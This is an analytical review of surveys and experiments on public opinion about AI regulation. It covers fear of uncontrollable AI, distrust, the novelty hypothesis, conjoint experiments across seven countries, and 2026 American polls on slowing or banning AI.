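In a June 2023 telephone survey for the German federal government, 1,506 people aged 14 and over answered questions about AI and regulation. Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, analyzed the answers with a Bayesian network, a statistical model that links each answer to the few others that best predict it. Researchers can fix one answer in the model and see how the probabilities of the others change.

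About 40 per cent of respondents strongly agreed that they feared AI would become uncontrollable, and another 30 per cent somewhat agreed. The table gives the model's estimates, in per cent, of what people with each level of fear thought of the European Union's AI rules. The rest in each row did not know.

| Fears AI will become uncontrollable | Rules not strict enough | Rules appropriate | Rules too strict |
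|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly disagree | 16.5 | 54.6 | 19.6 |
| Somewhat disagree | 14.0 | 64.5 | 14.0 |
| Somewhat agree | 27.9 | 54.0 | 10.9 |
| Strongly agree | 47.8 | 35.3 | 8.8 |

The most fearful people were about three times as likely as the least fearful to want stricter rules. But fear was almost unrelated to whether people wanted any legal requirements, because 90 per cent of respondents wanted them. Support was 93 per cent among those who thought the EU rules too weak, 92 per cent among those who thought them appropriate, and still 73 per cent among those who thought them too strict. Combining these figures with the table gives support of roughly 91 per cent among the most fearful and 88 per cent among the least. A yes-or-no question about regulating AI therefore misses most of the relationship between fear of losing control and demand for regulation.

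Cremaschi and colleagues also report that this fear explains 87.7 per cent of the variance in opinions of the EU rules. That figure probably describes a share of the variation that the network can predict, which is much smaller than the total variation. Their table implies that fear accounts for only about 9 per cent of the differences between individuals in whether they called the rules too weak. Only about 23 per cent of respondents had heard of the EU rules, and many of the others may have been expressing a general wish for strictness.

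The survey question did not specify who would be unable to control AI, so some respondents may have been thinking of its developers and others of humanity as a whole. The fearful respondents' wish for stricter rules suggests that few of them thought control was impossible, since anyone who did would have had little reason to care how strict the rules were. The model can't establish that the fear came first, because people who already favour tough regulation may be quicker to agree that AI is dangerous.

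### Powerlessness and suspicion

Some people who feel powerless may become suspicious instead of asking for protection. According to Gibbs and colleagues, people who lack control would sometimes rather believe in a hostile plan than in chance, because a conspiracy makes events seem orderly. In *Suspicious of AI?*, Zhao, van Prooijen and colleagues (2025) examined whether AI provokes such beliefs. They asked 300 Americans how far AI could operate without human help, how powerless it made them feel, and whether they agreed with ten statements about AI-related plots. The plotters were governments and corporations in some statements and AI in others.

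People who considered AI more autonomous felt somewhat more powerless (a correlation of 0.19) and believed more of the conspiracy statements (0.32). Powerlessness and conspiracy beliefs were more closely related to each other (0.53), but most participants did not feel powerless, and the average was 1.98 on a scale from 1 to 7. Zhao and colleagues found that perceived threat to society, but not powerlessness, could account for the link between autonomy and conspiracy beliefs.

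Three experiments showed that descriptions of AI can change these beliefs. In one, 400 people read about an invented shopping assistant that either needed instructions from its users or worked without them. On a seven-point scale, average agreement with the conspiracy statements was 2.83 for the dependent version and 3.74 for the autonomous one. The result held for a banking chatbot and in another experiment in the United States and China. Agreement was also higher when the AI served the company's interests than when it served the user's. These experiments did not measure powerlessness, so they don't show that autonomy causes it.

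The scale includes at least one plausible statement, that governments and corporations use AI to monitor people constantly and infringe their privacy. A person could agree with it after reading ordinary news about surveillance. Zhao and colleagues did not ask about regulation either. Such suspicion could raise or lower demand for rules, because someone who suspects companies of misusing AI has a reason to want oversight, while someone who suspects the government has a reason to fear giving it more power over AI.

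### Distrust as a rival explanation

People may want AI regulated because they distrust those in charge of it, with dread playing little part. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat et al., 2025) provides the most direct test, using a mid-2023 survey of 1,099 American adults. The survey measured trust in governments, AI companies and AI systems, and measured perceived risk with four statements about human extinction and harm to the respondent, to Americans and to future generations. Respondents also rated their support for slowing AI development and for banning certain advanced AI, such as AI smarter than humans.

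The table shows the percentage of the variation in support that each set of answers explains. The first row comes from squaring the correlations that Bullock and colleagues report, and the other rows come from their regressions. The background characteristics include age, gender, income, politics and exposure to AI.

| Predictors | Slowing AI development | Banning advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk alone | 36 | 41 |
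| Trust and background characteristics | 28 | 20 |
| All of these together | 46 | 46 |

Adding perceived risk to trust and background characteristics raises the share explained by 18 points for slowing AI and 26 points for bans, while adding them to perceived risk raises it by only about 10 and 5 points. These survey results contradict the claim that distrust matters instead of perceived risk.

Distrust could still be one reason people see AI as risky. People who trusted AI companies were less supportive of slowing AI, but this relation shrank by about half once Bullock and colleagues controlled for perceived risk, and the relation with support for bans disappeared. Distrust of companies may make AI seem more dangerous, which then makes people want rules, or people who already consider AI dangerous may come to distrust the companies that build it. Either explanation fits these results, and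 a single survey cannot show which came first. The survey also did not measure dread directly, since a person can agree that AI may harm future generations without feeling gut-level fear.

In a simple comparison of Bullock and colleagues' data, people who trusted the government more were less supportive of slowing AI (a correlation of −0.28) and of bans (−0.20), because they also tended to trust AI companies and AI itself and so saw less need for restrictions. The researchers conclude that people who trust the government more are more supportive of regulation, but this holds only among people with similar trust in companies and AI, and the relation is weak (a standardised coefficient of 0.08).

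The coefficient rises to 0.16 for slowing AI and 0.12 for bans when the measure of trust also includes two questions about whether governments have the power to regulate AI. This is the closest the survey comes to testing whether people give up on rules they think nobody could enforce. The increase is in the expected direction, but it may have nothing to do with belief in government power, because an average of three questions usually predicts better than one.

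### Wanting oversight without trusting an overseer

*What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review of surveys mainly from North America and Europe, found general support for regulating AI. But trust in technology companies to govern themselves was low to middling, and trust in governments was often not high either.

Economists have found the same combination outside AI. *Regulation and Distrust* (Aghion, Algan and colleagues, 2010) compared up to 57 countries and found heavier business regulation both where people trusted each other less and where more people had no confidence in civil servants. The researchers' explanation is that citizens know officials may take bribes, but still prefer corrupt regulation to none because they expect dishonest businesses to do so much damage. Surveys of individuals supported this, since distrustful people wanted more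 government control even when they considered the government corrupt and ineffective. The pattern did not hold among poor countries, and it may not apply to AI because training an AI system is very different from opening a shop.

The explanation also doesn't fully fit American views of AI. It assumes that people consider businesses worse than the government, but respondents to Bullock and colleagues' survey trusted governments slightly less than companies as parts of the AI system (3.09 against 3.42 on a seven-point scale). But they leaned towards agreeing that governments have the power to enforce AI rules effectively (4.79), and they supported regulation to slow development (4.90). People seem able to support a regulator they consider powerful enough, even if they don't trust it much.

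In the same survey, trust in government had as weak a relation to support for bans as to support for slowing AI. This gives no sign that distrust makes people prefer bans, as it might because bans leave officials less discretion than case-by-case licensing does. However, Bullock and colleagues did not ask about licensing or offer a choice between regulators. To test for resignation better, researchers could ask separately whether respondents, developers and governments could control AI, and whether governments could stop its development. They would also need to ask what people would do to get the rules they want, because someone who has given up hope can still support regulation in a survey.

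## Whether demand for oversight falls as AI becomes familiar

Public demand for AI oversight may be temporary. Under the novelty hypothesis, people want rules mainly because AI is new, so their concern and their support for regulation should fall as they use it and learn about it. *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip*, a paper on moral psychology, raises this possibility. Portable cameras, drones and wearable devices all went through a "privacy panic" before people accepted them, and some current worries about AI may subside in the same way.

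There is evidence of a similar effect outside AI. *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous* found that personal experience with a new technology makes people less likely to believe that it corrupts the young. Socrates complained that writing would make students forgetful, but hardly anyone today worries that books corrupt people.

The classic risk-perception studies give the hypothesis less support. Gregory and Mendelsohn found that newness had no clear effect of its own on perceived risk. Nuclear power was still the most dreaded hazard in 2013, after it had become more familiar.

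### Two kinds of familiarity

People can become familiar with AI by using it, for example by asking a chatbot to rewrite their emails, and so learn what current products are good for and what mistakes they make. They can also become familiar with the argument that advanced AI could be catastrophic, perhaps because its developers would be unable to control it. That argument gives them reasons to worry about future systems, and using today's chatbots cannot show whether those worries are justified.

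Using a product makes it only partly familiar. Daily use makes a chatbot seem less new, but does not reveal delayed harms or how well scientists understand AI. Someone who learns the argument that AI could cause a catastrophe may come to think that AI is less well understood than they had assumed.

The two kinds of familiarity could therefore have opposite effects on support for oversight, but they are hard to separate because they often occur in the same people. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,320 American adults in June and July, 91 per cent of heavy users had heard at least a moderate amount about AI, compared with 53 per cent of non-users. Suppose using AI lowers support for stricter rules by 10 points and hearing more about its dangers raises it by 7. A researcher who compared users with non-users would then find a gap of only 3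 points, and might wrongly conclude that familiarity hardly matters.

### What users of AI want

The Annenberg survey asked people about regulation and the effects they expect AI to have over the next ten years. Heavy users had used AI many times or almost every day in the past month, and light users had used it less often. The table shows the percentage of each group who held each view.

| View | Non-users | Light users | Heavy users |
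|---|---|---|---|
| AI will be bad for the United States | 54 | 40 | 29 |
| AI will be bad for privacy and data security | 68 | 69 | 69 |
| AI will be bad for jobs | 58 | 59 | 57 |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 71 | 70 | 63 |
| Government has done too much to regulate AI | 13 | 8 | 6 |

Heavy users were much less pessimistic about AI's overall effect than non-users, but almost as likely to want more regulation. The 8-point difference on regulation could be due to sampling error. Heavy users were also the least likely to say the government had done too much. They worried about privacy and jobs as much as everyone else, which may be why their better opinion of AI did not make them content with the existing rules.

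Even a clear gap between users and non-users in support for stricter rules would not show that using AI changes people's minds. Suppose 50 people in a group of 100 like AI, and half of them want stricter rules. The other 50 dislike it, and 80 per cent of them want stricter rules. If 40 of those who like AI start using it, but only 10 of those who dislike it do, then 56 per cent of users and 74 per cent of non-users will want stricter rules, an 18-point gap, without anyone having changed their mind.

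Other comparisons are evidence against the novelty hypothesis. Uğur and Dursun found that AI users scored slightly higher than non-users on general anxiety about AI. In the Annenberg survey, 47 per cent of adults under 30 expected AI to be bad for the country, compared with 30 per cent of those aged 65 and over, even though the younger group used it more. If people mainly feared technologies they had not grown up with, the older group should have been more worried.

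### Following people as they use AI

Studies that question the same people repeatedly, or randomly assign people to use AI, can avoid the problem that people choose for themselves whether to use it. The Annenberg survey first ran in February and March 2026, and 1,241 people answered both waves. The share who thought the government had done too little rose from 65 to 68 per cent, a change too small to distinguish from zero. This is a weak test of the novelty hypothesis because respondents didn't use AI more over the four months between waves, and the share who had not used it in the past month rose from 16 to 21 per cent. The published results do not separate out the people who started using AI between the two waves, who would be the most informative group.

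An experiment from July 2023 provides the best evidence that using AI reduces support for rules. In *Rage Against the Machine?* (2024), Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia studied 1,041 working-age adults in the United Kingdom who had ChatGPT accounts. They randomly assigned 504 to do three short tasks with ChatGPT and the other 537 to do them without it. The tasks were improving an email about a workplace dispute, judging how persuasive two opposing texts were, and answering questions about a difficult text.

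People who had used ChatGPT were 7 to 10 percentage points less likely to see AI as a serious threat to humanity and less likely, by the same margin, to want the government to limit some forms of it. They were also 5 to 8 points more likely to see AI as beneficial. They became more supportive of government-provided training for workers, so they didn't turn against government action in general.

Whether familiarity caused these changes is less clear. Only 23 per cent of participants said they never used their accounts, so ChatGPT was not new to most. But the great majority of those who used it for the tasks found it useful, and they gave their opinions minutes later. Using ChatGPT to improve an email gives people very little evidence about whether AI threatens humanity, yet the experience changed their answers to that question. The most likely explanation is that a good experience made people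 feel more favourable towards AI in general, which lowered their estimate of its risks. Haslberger and colleagues did not test whether the effect lasted.

They contrast their result with an earlier experiment in Spain, in which people who were told about the risks of technology became more supportive of slowing technological change. The Spanish study suggests that learning about a technology's risks and using the technology can move opinion in opposite directions, though it was not about catastrophe from AI.

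Longer experience with AI may replace some worries with others. *Persona Migration and Expectation Recalibration in Generative AI Adoption* (2026) surveyed staff at a state transportation department before and after they tried Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. Afterwards, fewer worried about accuracy and data handling, but more worried about job skills and working practices. Even among staff whose opinion of Copilot had stayed the same or improved, the share choosing one of these workforce concerns rose from 20 to 43 per cent. The novelty hypothesis predicts the fall in worries about accuracy and data handling, but not the rise in workforce concerns. However, worrying about an office tool is not the same as demanding government oversight.

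### American views of AI science in 2024 and 2025

If the public viewed AI negatively because it was new, those views should have softened as AI products spread. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) tested this with surveys of 1,555 American adults in February 2024 and 1,716 in February 2025, drawn from a nationally representative panel. Respondents rated AI science and its scientists from 1 to 5 on 13 items covering credibility, prudence, bias, benefit, and whether scientists correct their mistakes. They rated science in general the same way, and a November 2023 survey of 1,538 people had asked about climate science.

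The table gives average scores for some items. Higher scores are more favourable, so a low score for unintended consequences means people think the science causes them.

| Item | AI, 2024 | AI, 2025 | Science in general, 2025 | Climate science, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unintended consequences | 2.26 | 2.33 | 2.85 | 2.99 |
| Scientists share my values | 2.65 | 2.67 | 3.19 | 3.31 |
| Scientists are trustworthy | 2.99 | 2.97 | 3.56 | 3.62 |
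| The science benefits me | 3.15 | 3.34 | 3.88 | 3.29 |
| Scientists are competent | 3.55 | 3.65 | 3.91 | 3.83 |

People thought AI scientists were fairly competent but did not trust them to foresee or avoid unintended consequences, the area where they scored lowest in both 2024 and 2025. Overall, people viewed AI significantly more negatively than science in general or climate science, and their views of AI did not change significantly between the two years. Walter and colleagues conclude that this negativity is more than a passing panic about a new technology.

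One year is a short time for reaching that conclusion, and 12 of the 13 scores did rise slightly. The score for personal benefit rose the most, by 0.19 points, which is more than sampling error would easily explain. Americans apparently came to see AI as more useful to themselves without becoming much less worried about its side effects. The study also compares yearly averages, so it can't show whether people who started using AI changed their views. Its policy questions were about federal funding for AI research, not regulation.

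Later polls also give little sign that concern is fading. Good Faith Media's *U.S. Adults Have Mixed Views of AI, Pew Study Finds* (2026) reports that the share of American adults who had used a chatbot rose from 33 per cent in 2024 to 49 per cent in 2026. According to the Pew Research Center (2026), 50 per cent felt more concerned than excited about AI in June 2025, and 52 per cent did a year later. On a question closer to oversight, Conjointly's *Americans are using AI, but they still don't trust it* found that support for a government-imposed pause on advancing AI capabilities fell slightly, from 64 per cent in June 2023 to 59 per cent in December 2025.

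### Politics and perceptions of AI

As people become familiar with a technology, their views of it can also harden if they learn which side their political party takes. Walter and colleagues found little sign of this for perceptions of AI. Political ideology explained 7 per cent of the variation in perceptions of AI science in 2024 and 2 per cent in 2025 (adjusted R²). It explained 17 per cent for science in general in 2025 and 31 per cent for climate science in 2023.

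Liberals rated all three fields more favourably than conservatives did, but the gap for AI was small and shrank from 0.48 to 0.28 points on the five-point scale, while the gap for climate science was 1.32 points. People's ideology and news sources together explained 17 per cent of the variation in perceptions of AI in 2024 and 7 per cent in 2025, compared with 49 per cent for climate science. Ideology also predicted support for federal funding of climate science and of science in general, but not of AI research.

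Opinions about regulating AI are more partisan than these results suggest. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey of June and July 2026, 80 per cent of Democrats and 58 per cent of Republicans thought the government had done too little. Different expectations about AI can't explain much of that 22-point gap, because almost as many Republicans (36 per cent) as Democrats (41 per cent) expected AI to be bad for the country. General attitudes to regulation probably explain more of it. Even so, most Republicans wanted more regulation, and the share who did had risen from 53 per cent in the first wave.

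### Orben's cycle of technology panics

In *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020), the psychologist Amy Orben offers an account of why worry about new technologies keeps recurring. She begins with a 1941 study by the paediatrician Mary Preston, who concluded that more than half of the children she examined were severely addicted to radio and film crime dramas. Few parents worry about radio dramas now, but many have similar fears about smartphones and social media.

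Orben divides the cycle into four stages:

1. A technology spreads, and people come to see it as a powerful cause of social change that they cannot control. They worry especially about its effects on children and other vulnerable groups.
2. Politicians gain attention by sharing the concern, but leave scientists to find the solution.
3. Scientists start almost from the beginning, because they have no general theory that would let them apply what they learned about earlier technologies.
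4. Their results come too slowly to guide policy. A newer technology then attracts public concern, and the cycle starts again.

In this account, worry grows as people adopt a technology, so wider use may not reassure them at first. Evidence doesn't end the worry. People usually stop worrying about an old technology because a newer one has taken its place.

AI fits parts of the first stage. In the Annenberg survey, 61 per cent of Americans expected AI to be bad for children's safety online, a higher share than for any of the other 12 areas except privacy. But most Americans also expected it to be bad for jobs, so the concern extends well beyond children.

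A Dutch study, *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?* (Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues, 2025), found no sign that a panic about ChatGPT was starting. The researchers surveyed the same group of people repeatedly during 2023 and analyzed 2,056 news articles about ChatGPT. The share of respondents who had heard of ChatGPT rose from 56 per cent at the start of the year to 88 per cent by the autumn. Those who had heard of it rated whether it would make society worse (1) or better (7), with an average of 3.58 at the start and 3.59 at the end. After allowing for each person's earlier answers, there was a slight trend towards more positive views. News coverage did not become more negative, and people who saw more negative coverage did not become more pessimistic.

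Dubèl and colleagues found that public awareness grew by more than half while average opinion hardly moved, which counts against both a sudden panic in 2023 and the idea that familiarity quickly reassures people. To explain the lack of panic, they suggest that ChatGPT seemed to threaten skilled workers more than vulnerable groups, that journalists and governments had learned to respond more calmly, or that the panic had not happened yet. They also note that governments had already begun to regulate language models, which does not fit a cycle in which politicians wait for scientists.

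The later stages fit AI better in one respect. In a more recent report in *Science*, Orben and a co-author argue that research on the harms of digital technology, including AI, is stuck in a "failing cycle" and moves too slowly for governments to hold companies to account. Risk-perception research is a partial exception to the third stage, since Hussain and colleagues rated AI on scales that closely follow those of 1978. On the fourth stage, no newer technology has yet displaced AI as a public concern.

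Even a perfect fit would not show that concern about AI is exaggerated. Orben's examples are mostly leisure technologies such as novels, comics and television, whose critics feared for children's health and behaviour. If those fears were mistaken, they could fade without much harm. Orben also draws on David Collingridge's argument that by the time a technology's harms become obvious, society depends on it so much that controlling it is slow and expensive. If the public lost interest in AI oversight as AI became ordinary, it might do so just as oversight was becoming harder to introduce.

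### Why AI may stay unfamiliar

Most products change slowly enough for people to get used to them. But AI developers keep adding capabilities, so someone who knew the weaknesses of a 2023 chatbot may have little idea what to expect from a system that can carry out long tasks on its own. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a slight majority of Americans said AI was developing faster than they had expected, and majorities in a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey thought it was advancing too quickly.

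New capabilities could keep concern about AI steady even if people get used to each one. Suppose 60 per cent of people worry about a capability when it first appears, and the share falls by 10 points a year. If a major new capability arrives every year and people think of the newest one when a pollster mentions "AI", the poll will find 60 per cent every time. Surveys could record worry moving from radio to television because the two had different names, but new AI systems are still called AI, so a question about "AI" would not show worry moving from one capability to the next.

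The novelty hypothesis is difficult to test with general questions about AI, because a flat trend could mean either that novelty never mattered much or that AI keeps becoming new again. Researchers could distinguish the two by asking the same people about particular capabilities when each one appears and again a year later. If novelty matters, concern about each capability should fall over that year, even if concern about AI as a whole does not.

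Concern can also shift to an aspect of AI that people had not considered before. Between the two waves of the Annenberg survey in 2026, opposition to new data centres in respondents' own areas rose from 49 to 61 per cent, while the share expecting AI to be bad for the country barely changed. Among heavy users of AI, opposition rose from 48 to 60 per cent.

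## How perceived risk translates into support for specific rules

A government cannot infer which rules people want from their worry about AI. One person may want safety tests before a new system's release and another may want a ban on more powerful systems, yet both would tell a pollster that AI needs regulation. People may also support a rule only until they learn its drawbacks or hear of one they prefer. Pollsters cannot discover any of this by asking about one policy at a time.

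### A conjoint experiment in seven countries

In a conjoint experiment, people choose between proposals whose features vary at random, which shows how much each feature affects their choices. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) used this method in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* with 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Each person compared nine pairs of proposals, three each on AI in work, policing and warfare. Before each set, participants read a short text on the benefits and risks of AI in that field.

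Every proposal had three features, and each feature had two possible versions. One of the choices looked like this:

| | Proposal 1 | Proposal 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The regulation would strengthen | people's safety against AI harms | technological innovation in AI |
| Its developers would be | government authorities | technology firms |
| It would regulate AI at the | national level | international level |

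Participants chose between two proposals and then rated both from 1 to 7. Someone who picks a proposal may care about safety, prefer governments to firms or prefer national rules, and one choice isn't enough to tell which. But the features vary at random, so safety appears with governments as often as with firms, and with national rules as often as with international ones. The other features balance out over all 128,151 choices, so if safety proposals win more often than innovation proposals, the stated purpose must be the reason.

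Safety proposals won about 56 per cent of the time and innovation proposals about 44 per cent, a gap of 12 percentage points. The other features mattered much less. Participants preferred governments to technology firms, and international rules to national ones, by only about 3 points each.

These gaps would be larger if they counted only direct comparisons, such as safety against innovation. In about 43 per cent of the pairs, both proposals had the same purpose, so that purpose won once and lost once. To produce the overall gap of 12 points, safety must have beaten innovation in about 60 per cent of the remaining pairs. By the same calculation, governments won about 53 per cent of their pairs against firms.

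Some of those choices were probably careless. Participants picked whichever proposal came first 55.8 per cent of the time, and about 39 per cent failed a demanding attention check. Neither problem undermines the main result, because safety proposals came first as often as innovation proposals, and people who passed the check had slightly stronger preferences than the full sample.

Participants in the experiment could not choose to leave AI unregulated. Those who voted for innovation were choosing a regulation meant to promote it, and participants rated even the less popular features above the midpoint of the scale. The proposals also included no trade-offs, so participants could choose safety without accepting slower growth or higher prices.

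Participants preferred safety about equally strongly for AI in work, policing and warfare. Their views about who should write the rules depended more on the use. They had no clear preference between governments and firms for AI at work, but preferred governments for policing and warfare. They favoured international rules most strongly for warfare, where one country's AI can harm another's people.

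### Where the countries differed

The table shows average agreement that AI "requires regulation", from 1 to 7, and which version of each feature people in each country preferred.

| Country | AI requires regulation | Purpose | Who develops the rules | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 5.59 | Safety, weakly | Governments | National |
| United Kingdom | 5.54 | Safety, strongly | Governments | International |
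| United States | 5.40 | Safety, strongly | Governments | No clear preference |
| Germany | 5.30 | Safety, strongly | Governments | International |
| Brazil | 5.28 | Safety, moderately | Firms, slightly | International |
| South Africa | 5.07 | Safety, moderately | No clear preference | International |
| India | 4.77 | Safety, weakly | No clear preference | International |

In China and India, the preference for safety was so weak that its statistical significance depends on whether the analysis weights the answers to match the population. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people there may put more hope in economic growth from AI. Even so, agreement that AI requires regulation was highest in China. That may partly reflect how people use rating scales, since Chinese participants also rated every proposal higher than people elsewhere did.

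The two leading AI powers were the only countries that did not prefer international rules. Fox News (2026) found in May 2026 that 51 per cent of American voters favoured coordinating AI regulation with other countries and 49 per cent favoured acting independently. About six in ten Democrats wanted coordination, and a similar share of Republicans wanted independence. The lack of a clear American preference in the conjoint experiment may therefore reflect disagreement between the parties.

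### Perceived risk and the preference for safety

Before showing any proposals, Lundgren and Tallberg asked participants whether AI "presents an opportunity or a risk to human society" and how predictable its consequences are. People who saw AI as a risk preferred safety to innovation by a substantially larger margin than people who saw it as an opportunity. The margin was also larger among people who considered AI's consequences unpredictable, which is close to one part of unfamiliarity, the sense that a risk is poorly understood. These results resemble Slovic's original finding that the more people dread a risk, the more they want it strictly regulated.

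But these are correlations. The experiment randomized the proposals, not participants' beliefs about risk and unpredictability. It therefore shows that a safety purpose makes people more likely to choose a proposal, but not that seeing AI as risky makes them value safety more. A cautious person might both see more risk in AI and prefer safe rules for any technology, and someone might describe AI as an opportunity because they already want fast innovation.

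The risk question also makes it hard to separate risk from benefit. Its scale ran from "always an opportunity" to "always a risk", so a person who expected AI to be both very useful and very dangerous had to answer near the middle. The comparison left out everyone who chose the midpoint.

People who saw AI as risky cared more about safety, but their preference for having governments rather than firms write the rules differed less from other people's. A frightened public might therefore insist on safety and still accept standards that technology firms wrote, provided the firms seemed serious about safety.

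Fear seems to affect how strict people want the rules to be more than whether they want any, as in the German survey that Cremaschi and colleagues analyzed.

Experiments that change people's beliefs are better evidence of cause. The Spanish experiment that Haslberger and colleagues cite suggests that learning about the risks of technology can change policy preferences, although its participants judged technological change in general rather than particular rules for AI.

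### Slowing AI and banning it

Bullock and colleagues treat slowing AI development as a softer policy and banning certain advanced AI as a stronger one. In their 2023 survey, among people with similar trust and backgrounds, when perceived risk was one standard deviation higher, support was 0.49 standard deviations higher for slowing AI and 0.59 higher for bans. Those differences are about 0.8 and 1.0 points on the seven-point scale.

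Perceived risk was thus somewhat more closely related to support for bans than to support for slowing AI. But average support was almost the same (4.79 for slowing and 4.71 for bans), and people who supported one tended to support the other (a correlation of 0.64). Respondents may not have seen a ban as much more drastic. The bans covered AI smarter than humans, the data centres large enough to train it, and sentient AI, so they would not have taken away any product that people were using in 2023.

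Respondents also rated each policy separately, so they could agree with all of them. Their answers show that many people would accept a ban, but not whether they would choose one over safety standards.

Trust mattered in this survey but not in the seven-country one, where Lundgren and Tallberg found that neither trust in technology firms nor trust in government was significantly related to agreement that AI requires regulation. A likely reason is that the surveys asked different questions. A person who trusts AI companies can easily agree that AI requires some regulation but has less reason to want the companies slowed down.

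### Using AI and governing it

In *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?*, O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues (2022) found that enthusiasm about AI makes surprisingly little difference to support for rules. In May 2021 they asked 3,524 American adults whether AI would benefit them and society, and whether it should be used, "carefully managed" and "regulated by the government".

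People who expected more benefit from AI were much more supportive of using it, but expected benefit was much more weakly related to support for managing or regulating it. This helps explain why heavy users in the 2026 Annenberg survey liked AI more than non-users but wanted more regulation almost as often. People who value AI can still want it to be safe, just as frequent flyers still want aircraft inspections.

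General values helped explain support for governance more than support for use. O’Shaughnessy and colleagues measured individualism (the belief that people should look after themselves without interference), egalitarianism, aversion to risk and scepticism about technology. Their full model explained 47 per cent of the variation in support for using AI, 24 per cent for careful management and 20 per cent for government regulation. Removing the effects of these values reduced those figures to 46, 9 and 8 per cent.

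Some of those values overlap with perceived risk. One of the four statements used to measure scepticism was that technology "has become dangerous and unmanageable", which is close to low perceived controllability. The study did not separately measure how dangerous people considered AI, so it can't show how much of the apparent effect of values is due to fear.

People with higher incomes and people in cities were more favourable both to using AI and to regulating it, while older and more conservative people were less favourable to both. Lundgren and Tallberg found that in December 2025 older people were more supportive of regulation, so the relation with age may have changed since 2021.

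O'Shaughnessy and colleagues conclude that perceived benefit "drives" attitudes to using AI, but their evidence does not support so strong a word. They assumed that perceived benefit influences support and not the reverse, and they acknowledge that models with other causal assumptions could fit the same answers equally well. The survey also predates ChatGPT, so many respondents had probably had little experience of the kind of AI that people use now.

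### American polls in September 2026

Three national polls in September 2026 asked about the pace and dangers of AI, soon after warnings about rogue AI agents and calls from AI company leaders for a slowdown. News organisations and universities, rather than campaign groups, ran the polls.

In the Quinnipiac University Poll released on 30 September, 73 per cent of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Of all respondents, 38 per cent were very concerned. The poll also found that 86 per cent supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", while 9 per cent opposed it.

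When pollsters asked which was the greater concern, 52 per cent of respondents chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 per cent chose autonomous AI agents doing so. Both are forms of AI catastrophic risk, so the result does not show that most people dismiss catastrophe. The difference could affect which rules people support, because those worried about misuse have more reason to want limits on who can use powerful systems, while those worried about autonomous agents have more reason to want tests of whether the systems obey. The published results do not show whether the two groups wanted different rules.

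Seventy-four per cent of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, which may be part of the appeal of "independent" standards. The word also doesn't specify who would write the standards, so respondents could imagine whichever overseer they liked. Support might have been lower if the question had named a government agency.

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey of 2,140 adults by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, held from 24 to 28 September. In total, 64 per cent said AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent said too slowly. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while only about half said the same of promoting innovation. Respondents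 rated each aim separately and did not have to trade one for another, but the order matches the preference for safety in the conjoint experiment.

Americans had little confidence that politicians would deliver what they wanted. In the AP-NORC survey, 39 per cent trusted neither main party to handle AI well, a larger share than trusted either one. In an earlier CBS News (2026) poll, conducted from 13 to 15 May, 67 per cent thought the government probably or certainly would not act to ensure appropriate use of AI.

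CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on 18 September, reports that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people. Its headline finding was that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

### "Guardrails", "slow down", "stop" and "ban"

Support falls as the wording becomes more restrictive, even among the same respondents. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 91 per cent thought it very or somewhat important for the United States to establish "guardrails" for AI. Guardrails could be anything from a voluntary code to a licensing system, so almost anyone can support them.

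The pollsters also offered four options for what American AI companies should do about the pace of development. Of the respondents, 47 per cent wanted companies to slow down, and another 30 per cent wanted them to "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated". A journalist could accurately report either that 77 per cent wanted a slower pace or a halt, or that fewer than a third wanted a halt.

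Support for a rule depends on the alternatives offered as well as the wording. The clearest evidence comes from a campaign group with an interest in the answers, so its figures need more caution. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) describes an online survey of 1,007 likely American voters on 10 and 11 June. The researchers presented three policies in pairs: mandatory safety standards, a ban on AI more powerful than today's until research proves it safe, and no regulation. The figures below are percentages, and the remaining respondents were unsure.

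| Choice | Preferred the first policy | Preferred the second policy |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78 | 8 |
| Mandatory standards or a temporary ban | 66 | 21 |
| A temporary ban or no regulation | 63 | 17 |

Support for the same ban was 63 per cent when the alternative was no regulation and 21 per cent when the alternative was standards. Nobody had to change their mind for this to happen, since a person who prefers standards to a ban and a ban to no regulation will choose the ban in the first case and reject it in the second. Most people who chose the ban over no regulation apparently did so to avoid having no rules.

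Questions about local data centres produced a similar result. Support for banning them was 57 per cent when the alternative was a data centre without AI rules, but 38 per cent when the alternative was one with safety standards and job protections.

The descriptions of the options may have favoured standards. The AI Policy Institute said the standards would prevent people from using AI to create biological weapons and prevent AI from evading human control, while no regulation would make users responsible for any illegal activity. An opponent of regulation would have described no regulation more attractively. The question format also made a difference. When respondents could only agree or disagree, 82 to 86 per cent agreed with three statements about keeping AI under control. In five questions that asked them to choose between two approaches, 62 to 78 per cent chose oversight.

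In a survey of 2,000 American adults by the campaign group Demand Progress in autumn 2025, 76 per cent said companies should have to prove their AI systems safe before releasing them (*AI Safety Toplines*, 2025). In the results, this question comes directly after one that mentioned AI developing weapons or blackmailing users. If respondents answered in that order, the examples may have increased support.

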